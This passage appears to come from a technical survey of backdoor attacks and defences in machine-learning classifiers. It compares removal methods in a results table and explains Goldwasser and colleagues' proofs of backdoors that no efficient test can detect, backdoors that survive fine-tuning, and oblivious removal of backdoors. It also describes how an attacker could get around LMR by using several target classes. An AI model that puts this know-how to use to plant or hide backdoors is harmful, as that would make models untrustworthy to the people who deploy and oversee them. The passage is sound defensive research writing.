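| Method | Nine ordinary attacks, average | Quantisation | Quantisation, second attack | Pruning |
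|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 24.6 | 84.0 | 8.5 | 83.0 |
| NAD | 23.2 | 1.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| I-BAU | 15.9 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 76.2 |
| RNP | 13.6 | 0.5 | 80.5 | 7.6 |
| MNP | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| EFRAP | 89.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| LMR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

LMR had the lowest figure in every column and lowered average accuracy on the ordinary attacks by only half a point. But Yang and colleagues overstate the gap by listing MNP as ineffective against backdoors that appear after compression, since MNP did nearly as well as LMR in their own results.

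The claim that LMR works with 0.1% clean data also needs qualifying, because the main tests used 1%. A separate test on one network and two attacks used as little as 0.02%, or ten images, and still reduced ASR to about 0.5%, though accuracy improved with more data. A more detailed test of pruning used 2% of the training data for cleaning and another 10% to guide the compression.

LMR also lowered accuracy more in that test, by 4 to 7 points on the uncompressed models. On VGG16, the trigger still worked 13% of the time after 60% pruning. A VGG16 model cleaned of a Blended backdoor classified 92% of clean images correctly but only 71% of triggered ones. The paper's ImageNet results come from a subset of 12 classes.

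The twelve attacks in these tests do not include Grond or DAR, and none was designed to withstand LMR. An attacker who expected LMR could give the model several target classes, because LMR lowers the score of only one class.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Experiments can show that a defence fails against a particular attack. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient method can tell certain backdoored models from honestly trained ones. The attacker's training procedure returns a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The researchers considered two situations, which differ in what the defender can see.

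In the first case, the defender can only query the classifier. The attacker can backdoor any model using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network, which reads part of the input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker flips the answer. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

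Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with access to the weights. This seriously hinders methods that compute a stand-in trigger, because finding a working trigger would mean forging a signature. Pruning might do better, because this construction does not hide the signature checker. The unit that reports a valid signature would be inactive on clean images, and Fine-Pruning removes units that are inactive on clean images.

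In the second situation, the defender sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof here covers much simpler models. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer, called random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a slightly different distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the value inside each bracket by about one half. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. A similar construction works for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the standard units in image classifiers,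 under a different hardness assumption.

This second kind of backdoor is easier to copy because its key is the same for every input. Anyone who sees one image with and without the key can subtract one version from the other to recover the key and reuse it. With a signature-based backdoor, seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone forge new signatures.

### Surviving further training

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make fine-tuning fail completely by converting any network into one that gives exactly the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever loss function the defender uses. The new network has one more layer, and its size is proportional to the original's.

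The construction protects the weights with a form of error correction, so changing any single weight does not affect the output. A simple version would store three copies of a number and use the middle value. Changing one copy slightly does not change the middle value, so the gradient for each copy is zero and fine-tuning leaves all three copies unchanged.

A defender would almost certainly notice this, because a network whose gradient is exactly zero for every error is clearly abnormal. A new student network trained on its answers would also lack the protection. The researchers leave open whether the backdoors that are hidden from someone who can read the weights can also survive gradient descent, and no construction in the paper has both properties.

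Another defence works at run time. It adds random noise to several copies of the input, classifies each one and averages the answers. This blocks any trigger much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise to block it lowers the classifier's accuracy.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. Their defence must return nearly the same answers whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. They can guarantee this only when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns and the inputs are spread uniformly over their whole range.

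For example, suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of n input numbers, and the defender wants the answer at a point x* that the attacker may have chosen. The defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x*. If the model gives 7 at distance 2 and 9 at distance 3, the estimate at x* is 3, regardless of what the model would output there. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates.

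Each of these points is uniformly random on its own, so an attacker can't corrupt many of them without making the model inaccurate overall. The points must be chosen with some care, because picking positions uniformly along the line would not give uniformly random points in the whole space.

Small errors grow in the process. If the 7 should have been 7.1, the answer at x* changes from 3 to 3.3. In n dimensions, the guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of up to 20n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that is about 61,000.

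The table summarises the four results. Here d is the degree of the polynomial, and constant factors are left out of the last column.

| Correct answers are close to | Labelled clean data | What the defender gets | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes/no inputs | Some | A whole new model | Constant |
| A linear function | None | One answer at a time | n |
| A linear function with harmless random noise | Some | One answer at a time, with no systematic bias | n^0.9 |
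| A polynomial of degree d | None | One answer at a time | (nd²)^d |

Fourier-heavy functions are combinations of simple patterns, each strong enough that any accurate model must contain it. They include small decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strengths on clean data instead of copying them from the model. For some of these functions, this method takes far less computation than the best known way of learning them from examples.

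The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples. The assumption about the correct answers is harder to check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no defence can offer this kind of guarantee for every task.

### Why deep image classifiers remain an open case

The two papers are compatible because one concerns detection and the other removal. Neither covers a deep image classifier whose weights the defender can read. The signature construction applies to deep networks, but it is undetectable only to a defender limited to queries. The stronger result covers networks with one hidden layer of random features, while training an image classifier adjusts many layers.

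The removal results don't apply to photographs either. Images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like static, and we can't infer a classifier's answers on static from its accuracy on photographs. Moving in a straight line through the space of possible images, starting from a picture of a stop sign, leads almost immediately to images that aren't road signs. The correct labels also have no obvious structure of the kind these proofs need.

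Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the same approach would work for wider families of functions that are common in real data. They also suggest that a defender who uses the model's weights might get better results.
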